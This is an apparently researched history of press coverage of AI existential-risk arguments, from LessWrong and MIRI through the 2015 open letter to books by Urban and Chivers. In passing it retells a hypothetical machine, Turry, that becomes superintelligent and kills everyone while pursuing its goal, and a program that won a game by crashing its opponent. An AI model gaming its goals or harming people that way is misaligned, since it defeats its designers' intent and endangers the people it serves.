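Many early comments were harsher than the student's post. One newcomer called the post an understatement and said that a recent quarrel, after which a popular contributor had left, would make any stranger suspect a cult. Others then went through published checklists for identifying cults and came to opposite conclusions about LessWrong. Somebody pointed out that a real cult would not have allowed the conversation.

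In February 2014 the student added a note at the top that partly retracted the post, though it is often described simply as a retraction. The student now thought the post had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the institute and put too much weight on the concerns it raised. The student wrote that those concerns had been legitimate but no longer applied to the organisation, which had changed a great deal since 2010. By then the institute had also sold the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, and dropped "Singularity" from its name.

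### Volunteers and the press

LessWrong's members had more ideas for reaching the public than contacts, and several wanted to write something themselves. In *A Less Wrong singularity article*, volunteers set out to produce a joint paper. A commenter who had reviewed models of the Singularity said it was needed because some ideas well known in the field existed only as folklore that nobody could cite. A reporter who wanted to check a quotation against the argument behind it would have had the same difficulty. The draft in LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* argues soberly that humans are unlikely to be close to the maximum possible intelligence, and that a machine could think faster and spread to new hardware. The archived page still describes the paper as upcoming.

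Other efforts came after an article had appeared. Members posted in the newspaper's comment section or argued among themselves about whether to send the article more readers. They had this argument over a feature on New York's "futurist set". The link to it was removed from a LessWrong discussion, *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*, apparently under a policy on hostile reporting that members could not find in writing. Objections to the removal drew heavy support, and one reader posted the link again.

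The most detailed press plan dates from just after this period, when Hollywood was about to release *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer. In *A big Singularity-themed Hollywood movie out in April offers*, a LessWrong member proposed that MIRI choose a spokesman who was comfortable on camera, ask the producers for an early screening and promise to bring a journalist, who would get an exclusive on MIRI's reaction. The member considered this a "no-brainer" for the producers. Unlike the 2011 plan, the proposal gave a reporter a reason to write on a particular day. But like most of the approaches to the press that LessWrong's members discussed in these years, it was a supporter's advice on a website. There is very little evidence that anyone at the institute pitched a story to a particular popular writer and got an answer.

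### Philosophers from Oxford and Cambridge

From 2012 journalists began to hear the argument from people at old universities, and risk replaced immortality as the main subject. In March of that year Ross Andersen interviewed Nick Bostrom for The Atlantic, under a headline that fairly summarizes Bostrom's view, "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction". The interview covers several ways humanity might end, only one of which is AI. Most of it consists of Bostrom's own answers, so there was little chance of his qualifications being lost.

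Andersen returned to the subject in *Omens*, an essay for the online magazine Aeon in February 2013. This time he visited Bostrom's institute in Oxford and gave AI much more space. Daniel Dewey, a researcher there, explained the argument from indifference to him using the comparison of ant colonies on a building site, and the essay presented the mechanism correctly to general readers. It isn't known whether Andersen or the institute made the first contact, but he went back for a longer look after the first interview, apparently because the subject interested him. No conference or press plan seems to have been involved.

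Cambridge got worse coverage. In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose subjects included AI, biotechnology and climate change. Newspapers called it a "Terminator" centre, and the BBC's headline was "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied", though none of the founders had predicted an uprising. The headlines referred to the film even though the university had started the story itself and had the Astronomer Royal and a professor of philosophy to speak for it.

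Two months later Price wrote about the centre himself, in The New York Times. He said he had become interested in the subject after a conversation with Tallinn, who believed he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. The essay delighted members of LessWrong. In *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, one of them called it far better than nearly everything similar, because Price understood that an AI could be dangerous without being malicious, and because he mentioned neither *The Terminator* nor Asimov's laws. Others admired how he had avoided defining "intelligence", a word that such discussions usually get stuck on.

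The member who posted the link complained that the newspaper's readers, though obviously intelligent, missed the point in their comments with "frustrating predictability". He urged everyone on LessWrong to comment on the article, saying this was how public opinion formed. One member added a note about the institutes in Oxford and California. Another drafted a longer reply about the speed of simulated brains and asked for corrections before posting it.

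Price's essay passes nearly every check, yet many readers misunderstood him. He was an advocate writing under his own name, so the misunderstanding didn't come from a reporter. Some of the trouble that researchers blame on journalists comes from the argument itself, because most people find its conclusion absurd.

### A book and a missing pamphlet

The period's one popular book on the danger was James Barrat's *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, published in the autumn of 2013. Barrat, a documentary maker, had interviewed Yudkowsky, Vassar and Omohundro as well as Kurzweil. The psychologist Gary Marcus discussed the book in an article for The New Yorker's website that October and took its central worry seriously. Muehlhauser said that he had spent "a fair amount of time" promoting the book, though he did not write or commission it.

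He said so in reply to a supporter who asked why MIRI had never produced anything so simple itself. The supporter's post, *MIRI strategy*, asks for a pamphlet, video or short essay that would persuade an intelligent person with no background in mathematics. The supporter argued that this would do more than a new theorem because it could reach a million people. About 20 minutes of conversation had convinced him. He wanted MIRI to write something in plain English, test it on the kind of people it hoped to reach, such as a management consultant or an entrepreneur with $20 million, and revise it until it stopped getting better.

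Muehlhauser replied that pamphlets work for wells in Africa because readers already know what a well is and why a village would want one, but the case for AI risk depends on too many unfamiliar ideas. The institute had once tried a four-page pamphlet, and "it accomplished nothing". In its early years Yudkowsky had appealed to people directly, but he attracted people who liked future technology, and they responded to his arguments more or less at random. So he wrote a long series of essays on how to think, and then *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction. Anyone who finished them was interested in thinking better, and in MIRI's experience such people were much more likely to do something useful when they later heard about AI.

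A further reply from MIRI's side gave illustrative numbers. A charity might have to hand out 1,000 pamphlets to win five useful people for wells (a success rate of 0.5 per cent), but 100,000 to win five for AI (0.005 per cent). These were guesses, and the supporter noted that one failed pamphlet is little evidence about all possible pamphlets. Nobody proposed printing two versions and counting the replies, although he had originally suggested something similar.

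MIRI and the supporter also had different aims. MIRI wanted a few people who could work on a hard mathematical problem, so it made sense to ignore almost everyone else. The supporter wanted concern to be widespread enough that nobody would build a dangerous machine by accident, which requires reaching a great many readers, most of whom will never work on the mathematics. Muehlhauser's answer is convincing for the first aim but has little to do with the second.

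A commenter who worked on general AI complained instead that MIRI had not persuaded him and his colleagues, although they had been paying attention and were the ones who might build the dangerous machine. He wanted a technical argument before anybody made a video. Another commenter proposed concentrating on senior academics and writers, and named Marcus, "not that he really gets it". This commenter argued that if established people took the subject seriously, young researchers, some of whom were pursuing it as a hobby during a doctorate in something else, could work on it without ruining their careers. MIRI kept favouring selected readers for roughly a decade before it resumed campaigning to the general public.

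## Famous names and the open letter of January 2015

In the spring of 2014, while MIRI was still looking for a few careful readers, the physicist Max Tegmark brought the argument to a much larger audience. Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and *Transcendence*, the film about the uploaded scientist, was about to reach cinemas. A LessWrong member had wanted MIRI to use the film to attract a journalist, and Tegmark and three co-authors used it to get into the press under their own names.

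### Four authors and one name in the headline

The physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Tegmark, and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek wrote *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). The Huffington Post published it on the weekend the film opened in the United States. The Independent, a British newspaper, then ran almost the same text on 1 May (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014).

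They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". They mentioned autonomous weapons and economic upheaval as nearer problems, then discussed Good's idea of a self-improving machine. They argued that people would prepare if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, yet hardly anyone was preparing for AI.

The short article by Hawking and colleagues lists things a superintelligence might do, such as outsmart financial markets and develop weapons nobody understands, but never explains why it would do them in ways that harm us. It leaves out the argument from indifference, which is that a superintelligence could harm people without bearing them any malice. Readers had to supply a motive themselves, and the only one readily available came from the film mentioned in the article's opening sentence.

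Tegmark probably wrote the first draft. The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest*, an interview with him that spring, credits him with having "rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries". An earlier essay of his on the same theme reads much like the joint article. The open letter of January 2015, which names Tegmark as its contact, reuses the article's sentence about the benefits of AI almost word for word. It is less clear who approached the two editors.

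The authors also had a stake in what they recommended. They complained that little serious research on the subject went on outside four nonprofit institutes, which they named. Tegmark had co-founded one of them, and he, Hawking and Russell all sat on the advisory board of another, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014). The Independent's notes on the authors listed their posts and prizes but none of these connections. The Future of Humanity Institute, another of the four, told its readers that the article cited its work, although the article only names it.

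Hawking's name came first in the byline because the authors signed in alphabetical order. The Independent's editors then named only him in the headline, followed by a question in quotation marks about whether we are taking AI seriously enough. That question does not appear in those words in the text. The line below the headline correctly credits "a group of leading scientists".

Other outlets took the headline further. TechRadar ran *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*. Its text named all four authors, who had mentioned Siri only as an achievement that would look small beside what was coming. In June, Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* attributed the article to Hawking alone and called him "Nobel-winning", though it was Wilczek who had won the Nobel Prize.

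Russell disappeared from these stories, though he was the only AI researcher of the four authors and had co-written the field's standard textbook. He got more attention on radio, where he and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had 26 minutes in Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014) to discuss the film and what really worried them about AI. But an article by Russell alone would surely have produced fewer headlines, and Tegmark presumably knew that when he asked Hawking to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* praises Hawking for being willing to sound the alarm.

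### A book, a demon and an interview

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a dense book from a university press, came out that summer and persuaded people who could spread its argument. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important, Bill Gates recommended it, and supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told his Twitter followers that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

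Newspapers and websites varied in how much of Bostrom's caution they kept. Tom Chivers reviewed the book at length for The Telegraph. The Week used a film title, *Rise of the machines*, as its headline but then asked whether computers "could" pose a threat. Vox, an American news site, ran the headline "Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all". Czapala (2014) reposted that headline unchanged on an electronics forum, along with the story's opening, which describes the book as being about what happens "if and when" general AI arrives. Anyone who read only the forum's list of topics saw a prediction without that condition. A scholarly review took longer to appear. Brundage (2015) submitted *Taking superintelligence seriously* to a journal in September 2014, and it appeared online the following August.

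In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". The comparison is misleading about why AI could be dangerous, because a demon is malicious and Bostrom's paperclip maker isn't. It does fit the argument that people developing AI are overconfident about controlling it. Reporters could quote the line without explaining either point.

Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", though he gave no date. He argued that machines could redesign themselves quickly, while humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", would be unable to compete and would be superseded.

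By then, some AI researchers were tired of these warnings. In *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, quoted Musk and Hawking and called such talk fear mongering. He argued that the popular fear comes from confusing intelligence with autonomy and assuming that a clever computer will form goals and a will of its own. This argument works well against the films but less well against Bostrom and Omohundro, who worry about a machine that pursues the goal people gave it.

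Fortune's *Forget the naysayers* (2015) later sorted the famous names and the sceptics into two camps. Its writer said the sceptics thought doomsday concerns were "overblown", but the full headline overstated this reassurance with the claim that robots "pose no threat to humanity".

### The letter from Puerto Rico

On 2 January 2015 about 70 researchers began a three-day meeting at a hotel in San Juan, at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) names the institute and Jaan Tallinn as the funders. Musk attended. The organisers had planned the meeting for at least six months. They told no reporters about it and later declined to give Popular Science a full guest list, because they wanted people to speak freely. In a poll, the AI researchers there estimated when human-level AI would be at least 50 per cent likely. The Future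 of Life Institute reports that the median answer was 2045 and that some guesses ran to hundreds of years.

The Future of Life Institute released its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on Sunday 11 January. The institute's website now dates the letter to October, but Galef (2015) announced it for the institute that day in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The text is mild. It describes steady progress in speech recognition, driverless vehicles and translation, and says that even small improvements are now worth large sums, which attracts more investment. It recommends "expanded research" on making capable systems robust and beneficial, and sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document lists research topics in economics, law, computer security and other fields. Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring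 artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) names Daniel Dewey, who had explained the ant colonies to Ross Andersen, as one of its principal authors.

The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence" or "robot". Its drafters reused one sentence from the 2014 article, about AI's huge potential benefits, but left out the later warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history.

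This restraint brought in people who disagreed with one another. Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Mitchell of the 2009 panel signed, and the letter cites that panel as a forerunner. The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company, also signed, as did three leading researchers on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser signed, and so did Etzioni, a month after his attack on fear mongering, and George Dvorsky, a contributing editor at the science website io9.

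Hawking and Musk also signed, but Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th on the institute's current list of prominent signatories. Neither was among the ten authors AI Magazine credited when it printed the letter at the end of the year (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015).

The total number of signatures is less informative. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers on the first day, and CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported more than 1,000. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) reported over 6,000 and noted that anyone could sign online.

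### CNET and the BBC against the letter

The technology site CNET covered the letter in Statt (2015), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, and BBC News covered it in *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. Comparing both stories with the letter, using the six checks, gives mixed results.

| Check | The letter | CNET | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Asks for more research | Experts "protect mankind from machines" | Experts "rein in" research |
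| Probabilities and conditions | No figures; "potential pitfalls" | Smarter machines are a matter of "when -- not if" | Risks "could wipe out humanity", in a description of the institute |
| Time horizon | None | "Decades away" | None in the opening |
| Expertise | AI researchers head the list | Names DeepMind's founders, MIT, IBM and Microsoft | Leads with "scientists including" Hawking and Musk |
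| Mechanism | Systems that don't do what people want | A "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave people | Hawking on humans losing an evolutionary race |
| Picture | None | An ape-like robot | A clip of Hawking |

CNET's story is fairly good on timing and expertise. "Decades away" fits the median guess in San Juan, and Statt's opening puts AI researchers and companies ahead of celebrities. The story is far worse on the mechanism and in its choice of picture, which shows Charlie, a robot that walks on four limbs and had been on show at a trade fair. A repost, *And just how do you stop every government or scientist* (2015), preserves the caption, according to which Charlie might be useful on the moon or might be "a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction". That was presumably a joke.

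The BBC's story is calmer, but its headline contains the worse error. It refers to reining in research, when the signatories had asked for more of it. The opening line, about ensuring that AI research benefits mankind, is much closer to the letter. Musk is also not a scientist, and Hawking was not an AI researcher.

Silicon Republic and IFLScience both used the word "pledge", although the letter only makes recommendations. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) described the letter as a deal "to keep AI from ending humanity" and used a picture of a Terminator. An IFLScience caption said that leading thinkers wanted to prevent "the creation of terminators".

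Haste doesn't explain this, because other newsrooms were just as fast. The news agency AFP published *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) on 12 January. The next day, the blogger af334 (2015) reposted a report, *Experts including Elon Musk call for research to avoid AI 'pitfalls'*, whose headline takes the word "pitfalls" from the letter. Even so, the AFP story appeared with a photograph of a humanoid robot.

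Reporters had some reason to mention extinction. The BBC correctly told its readers that the Future of Life Institute exists to reduce risks of that kind, and the research document has a section on superintelligence. Four days after the letter came out, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, a donation that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots described as a way of carrying out the letter's request. In the video announcing the gift, he talked about scenarios in which civilisation does not recover. The letter was bland partly so that people with very different fears could sign it, and a reporter who asked the organisers why they had arranged it would have heard about extinction as well as nearer-term problems such as mortgage software.

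### An invented panic or a neglected danger

That week's Popular Science article contrasting the letter with the headlines about it also accused journalists of lying. Its writer argued that CNET and the BBC had read a document online, interviewed nobody who worked on it, and then supplied "context" by recycling remarks from Musk and Hawking, neither of whom specialises in AI. By this account, the story of an AI apocalypse gets weaker as a journalist does more reporting.

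The writer's sources were annoyed. Selman told him that he and his colleagues wanted to calm the hysteria and draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software that digs too far into an applicant's data. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us", and a few people could study it, much as theoretical physicists calculate the effects of some cosmic disaster. He also argued that when a problem's difficulty grows exponentially, more computing power achieves very little, so a machine that could improve itself in principle might make no progress in practice. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence.

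Selman's use of "us" is doubtful. He could speak for researchers who wanted to calm people, as the 2009 panel he had co-chaired did, but not for Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who had signed the same letter. The Popular Science writer said that researchers who were extremely worried about superintelligence were an extreme minority, but gave no figure. After Musk's donation, he added an update conceding that he had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence straight away.

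Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had made the opposite complaint in August 2014. His satire, *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, applies the habits of AI coverage to dangers that readers already take seriously. Its imagined journalists warn that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation and might also put thousands of people out of work. They report that carbon dioxide could set off runaway warming, but add that cautious scientists point out that levels aren't that high yet. They describe an incurable plague as fascinating for people who like microbiology.

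In the sharpest example, tacticians fear that Russia will invade Ukraine and mention that the 5th Battalion might parachute in at night. Experts reply that this battalion can't make night jumps, and a reporter concludes that there will be no invasion. The reporter is mistaken. If the chance of an invasion is 30 per cent, and a night drop by that battalion accounts for a tenth of it, ruling out the drop still leaves 27 per cent. Likewise, a critic who shows that one story about AI is far-fetched has removed only that story's share of the risk.

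Alexander's comparison assumes a credible threat, which his opponents deny. Russia had an army and a border with Ukraine, whereas nobody had built anything like a superintelligence. One of his readers asked what had happened to the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. It is also fair to ask people who predict a disaster for at least one way it could happen that survives criticism. If they withdraw each example as a mere illustration once somebody rebuts it, nobody can test their claim.

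Another reader offered a kinder explanation of the coverage and didn't really blame the reporters. He said most people who call their field AI work on software for particular tasks, so a reporter who calls a few of them will hear, and report, that the dangers are ordinary. Alexander admitted at the top of the post that the media had done much better than he expected.

The two writers criticize opposite faults because they disagree about the danger. Popular Science's writer thinks it is remote and sees alarm as the typical fault, while Alexander thinks it is serious and notices when somebody dismisses it. Each can still be right about the articles he has in mind, and one article can have both faults. Statt's first sentence, for example, frightens readers with a sociopathic supercomputer and reassures them that it is decades off. In both cases the reporter has replaced the argument with a scene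 from a film, and can then either scare people with the scene or refute it. Better reporting would correct both faults without settling who is right about the danger.

Popular Science's writer and Alexander both object to sensational imagery. The Popular Science writer complained of headlines that evoke androids stamping on skulls. In one joke, Alexander puts a rigorous explanation of climate change beneath a still from the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*.

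### Robots with red eyes

The Future of Life Institute was inconsistent in its dealings with the press. Galef's announcement of the letter lists "sample media coverage" and links, without comment, to CNET, the BBC and Popular Science's attack on both.

In July 2015 the institute organised another open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The Conversation's *We must stop killer robots before they are built* used the campaigners' own phrase, "killer robots". NextShark's *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak Warn* had a headline about "Impending Killer Robot Wars". "Impending" is an exaggeration, but a picture of an armed robot would have been accurate this time, since the letter was about armed machines. The institute was now asking editors to remember which of its letters was about the famous signatories' fear of robots and which was about their fear of software.

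Talking directly to reporters didn't solve the problem either. Later that year a Scientific American columnist interviewed Tegmark, who explained the argument from indifference by asking whether the columnist would go out of his way to stamp on an ant. The headlines were *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* and *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*.

The institute makes its most careful attempt at a correction on its page of myths. It objects to pictures of red-eyed robots and singles out the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". It calls such articles "rather impressive" because they sum up exactly the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. It also sympathises with robotics pioneers such as Rodney Brooks, whom the tabloids have made to look like villains, and gives the heat-seeking missile as an example of a machine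 that has a goal without having feelings.

Further down, the institute recommends some press articles, including "Stephen Hawking Is Worried About Artificial Intelligence Wiping Out Humanity" and "Artificial Intelligence could kill us all". The articles may well be better than their headlines, but an editor who looked to the list for guidance would conclude that such headlines were acceptable.

There is little sign that the page changed what newspapers printed. A few examples can't show a trend, but the quotations of 2014 did last. Some years later the NZ Herald profiled Russell, who had by then spent years explaining the problem in his own words. The writer introduced the subject with Musk's remark about a demon and Hawking's about the end of the human race, then reported that Russell "essentially, agrees with all of it".

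## Writers who took up the subject at length

Most reporters who covered the open letter of January 2015 had about a day to do it. That month Tim Urban, an American blogger who explains large subjects with jokes and stick figures, published an essay on superintelligence that had taken him weeks. Over the next nine years, other writers spent months or years on the subject. These longer pieces had room for the conditions, dates and mechanism that headlines leave out. The writers also got to know the people who worry about AI, who were often easier to write about than their reasons for worrying.

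### Tim Urban's stick figures

Urban seems to have come to the subject without anyone pitching it to him. In *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, Kottke (2015) wrote on his links blog that Urban had begun researching AI and was so affected by what he found that he wrote two long posts. Urban worked mainly from books and papers, including Bostrom's and Kurzweil's, so he needed no special access.

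Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, starts with programs that do one thing, such as play chess or plan a driving route, and asks how soon a machine might match a person at everything. He opens the second post, on Wait But Why (2015), by welcoming readers to a series whose title begins "Wait how is this possibly what I'm reading". He then tells the story of Turry, a machine whose goal is to write notes by hand. Turry gets steadily better at it, becomes superintelligent and kills everyone, still with the same goal. Urban frames the subject entirely around ideas, and the people who hold them appear mostly as regions on a cartoon map, where the worried live on "Anxious Avenue".

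The first post had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second appeared. One reader made a shortened version and posted it on Product Hunt, a site for new products, giving the full essay's length as 23,532 words, or an hour and a half of reading.

Luke Muehlhauser, then still at MIRI, liked the posts and corrected them anyway. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, agreed with Urban in general and then went through the text quotation by quotation. Many of the corrections concern speed:

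- Urban wrote that scientists had just emulated the brain of a flatworm. Muehlhauser's entire comment is "No we haven't."
- Urban gave 2040 as the middle estimate for human-level AI. That figure combined several surveys, including some of people who mostly weren't AI scientists. The most-cited AI scientists gave 2050.
- Urban credited Kurzweil with a good record and linked to a claim that 86 per cent of his predictions were right. Kurzweil had done the marking himself.
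- Urban imagined a machine becoming 170,000 times more intelligent than a human in 90 minutes. Muehlhauser pointed out that learning often means waiting for something to happen in the world, and that for such a machine even a one-second experiment is slow.

These slips all make superintelligence look closer or faster than the evidence supported. But Urban understated how worried some researchers were about the danger. He described the residents of Anxious Avenue as nervous and tense, but Muehlhauser wrote that many of them were roughly 65 to 85 per cent confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. One of the more hopeful researchers Muehlhauser knew still put the risk at about 35 per cent.

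Muehlhauser considered his last clarification the most important. Urban had described developers who get a simple goal working and assume they can revise it for safety later. Muehlhauser suspected that most designs could never be made safe, whatever goal people gave them. He compared the task to giving a security expert, Bruce, three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. Bruce can't secure Windows itself, because Microsoft built it to be easy to use, flexible and affordable. He succeeds only because other teams have spent decades designing a secure system from scratch. Muehlhauser then invited gifted mathematicians to apply for a job at MIRI. Two years later he added a note that this view of the problem was contentious.

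Urban did get the mechanism right. When he wrote that nobody warning about AI meant the evil machines of films, Muehlhauser replied "Thank you" and said he was tired of explaining this even to AI scientists. Urban at one point wrote that Turry "turned Unfriendly", as if she had changed sides, but he explained much later in the essay that she hadn't. A 23,000-word essay has room to correct a loose phrase like this, but in a short news story the phrase might well become the headline.

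In *Wait But Why*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website, Guan (2015) recommended the essay as "a perfect primer for the layperson". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made an audio recording of the first part for its students.

### The case against mass coverage

The Centre for Effective Altruism was among those best placed to seek articles like this, but it decided to seek fewer of them. It is one of the main organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and that became a large funder of work on AI risk. The centre had once made the mass media a key focus, and *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) explained why it had moved away from them.

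Vaughan starts from the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line and comes out as nonsense. Fewer errors would creep in if the players wrote the message down, and none would if they forwarded it by email. Fidelity is the amount of the original message that survives. Vaughan judges a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how much nuance it allows, whether the audience is in a setting where people change their minds, and whether the speaker can adapt the message after seeing how people respond. A long private conversation does well on all four criteria, while a political argument on Twitter does badly on all of them.

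Vaughan's example is "earning to give", the advice that some people should take well-paid jobs so they can donate the money. A philosopher had set out the idea in a 15-page paper, and the full case depends partly on who would otherwise have taken the job. Supporters gave the press a simpler version and got headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* separates how much people know about an idea from how favourably they feel towards it, and Vaughan worries that coverage raises the first without the second. But a bad headline does more harm than no headline only if first impressions last. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, a careful explanation would win over 300 and a crude headline only ten. The movement loses 290 potential supporters if the headline makes the others unwilling ever to read the explanation, but none if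 they would still read it with an open mind. Vaughan gives no measurements to show that first impressions last, and the graduate student who criticised Yudkowsky's remarks in 2010 had relied on much the same assumption.

Vaughan later qualified this, saying that some misunderstandings matter less than others and that garbling the idea of donating to effective charities does fairly little harm. Garbling AI risk probably does more. A reader who remembers only that the first superintelligence will be all-powerful may decide that his own country should build it. One supporter of the model, who has a background in political social media, has argued that silence also does harm, because people will hear about the movement anyway from opponents or careless friends, and nobody will correct the story if its members stay away.

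Urban's essay does well on Vaughan's questions. It covers many ideas at length, people chose to read it, and a blogger can answer comments and change his text. It was also mass coverage, which shows that a large audience doesn't have to mean low fidelity. Sharing a link passes on the text unchanged, so the 22,000 shares also spread Urban's mistakes. The distortion in the 2040 estimate came from his choice of survey figure, before anyone shared the essay.

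A two-sentence item from the Lauder Institute, at the University of Pennsylvania, has 25 words, about one for every 940 of Urban's. The first sentence is "A superhumanly smart AI is not going to take over the world." The second adds that people "might get in its way" and attributes the view to Urban.

As Vaughan would expect, the item leaves out nearly everything, including the dates, the self-improvement and the disagreement among experts. It keeps the argument from indifference and the word "might". Its most serious error is in the opening sentence. Urban denied that anyone serious expects a film-style revolt, but the item flatly assures readers that AI won't take over, even though his own story ends with Turry killing everybody. The item could have been accurate and two words shorter: "A superintelligent AI wouldn't have to hate people to wipe them out, Tim Urban argues. It might simply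 need what they live on." As the model predicts, a short item loses most of an argument, but an editor who understands the argument can choose what to keep.

### A profile of Bostrom and a book about his readers

In November 2015 The New Yorker published Raffi Khatchadourian's long profile of Bostrom, the source of the comparison between *Superintelligence* and *Silent Spring*. It isn't clear who approached whom first, but the book was already so well known that a magazine writer was unlikely to need a tip. Khatchadourian spent time with Bostrom in Oxford and accompanied him to a meeting at the Royal Society in London.

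The profile covers Bostrom's Swedish boyhood and his diet, as well as the argument, its history and its critics. Its most valuable passage is an exchange the reporter witnessed at the London meeting. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network researcher, said he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he did the research, and Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Hinton also said that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He had signed the same open letter as everyone else, so a reporter working from the letter could not have got that answer. Bostrom does not seem to have published any list of complaints about the profile.

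The British journalist Tom Chivers's path to the subject is easier to trace. He reviewed *Superintelligence* for The Telegraph in 2014, when much of the press was comparing the book to *The Terminator*. Chivers evidently understood it, and some rationalists emailed him. The rationalists are a loose community, interested in clear thinking and often in AI, that grew up around LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. Chivers began talking to them and reading Yudkowsky's essays. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and for an article Chivers asked Yudkowsky whether this was a step towards superintelligence. A literary agent then suggested over lunch that he write a book, which was published in 2019 as *The AI Does Not Hate You*.

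This is the clearest success of contact with an individual writer in these years, and it took only a few emails. The rationalists wrote to Chivers, who had already shown that he could follow the argument, without pitching a story, and his book came out five years later. He kept his distance from some of their conclusions, although people who write only to journalists they like might be expected to end up with flattering books. He set out to portray the rationalists as "a fascinating group of truth-seekers and weirdos" as well as to explain their fears.

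Alexander, who had a reputation for being very nice, was stand-offish with Chivers, and Yudkowsky was wary of him. Chivers thought their caution was sensible. He theorized that many rationalists lack a social filter, get into trouble for saying things they believe are true, and see journalists as a source of more trouble. Paul Crowley, a member of the community, took Chivers to meetings and vouched for him, but Chivers considered himself on its fringe.

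The book gives roughly equal weight to people and ideas, and its title describes the mechanism accurately. One of its examples concerns programs that learned to play noughts and crosses against one another on an unlimited board. One program began making moves billions of squares away. Its opponent ran out of memory trying to model a board that size and crashed, so the first program won by default, which met the goal its programmers had set. This true story involves no robots, and it explains the danger better than most comparisons with films.

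Chivers had doubts about where the reasoning led. If the future could contain enormous numbers of people, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction seems to outweigh any other good deed. This reminded him of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return it with so much money that even a tiny chance he is honest makes handing it over a good bet. Chivers gave his own donations to charities that fight malaria and worms. One reader objected that the name properly applies to probabilities below about one in a trillion. That's fair, since someone who puts the risk from AI at one in ten doesn't need tiny probabilities to justify concern. But Chivers also doubted that his money would make much difference to a large research institute, which the objection doesn't address.

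### Cade Metz and Slate Star Codex

Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, also approached the rationalists through somebody they knew. In June 2020 he told Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, that he was writing about Alexander, the blog and its readers. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) describes spending many hours answering Metz's questions and as many urging other people to talk to him. Some refused, and a few were livid that Aaronson had passed on their email addresses without asking.

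Alexander writes in *Statement on New York Times Article* that the newspaper first said it was interested in his early warnings about the coronavirus, but that it had also discovered his surname and meant to print it. Alexander, a psychiatrist, feared for his safety and thought that patients who read his daily opinions would have too personal a relationship with him. When the newspaper insisted, he deleted the blog and replaced it with a protest, which 513,000 people read. He later quit his job and began blogging again under his full name.

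*Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (Metz, 2021) appeared that February. Its subheading describes the blog as "a window into the psyche of many tech leaders", which plainly frames the story around people and their influence. Aaronson said the article contained no false statements but kept insinuating bad motives through word choice and omissions. Metz had told him that the rationalists' early warnings about covid were part of the reason for the story, but the article left them out, including those of Kelsey Piper, who writes for Vox's Future Perfect. Alexander compared the article's truthfulness to that of a summary of *The Wizard of Oz* in which a girl kills the first person she meets and then joins three strangers to kill again.

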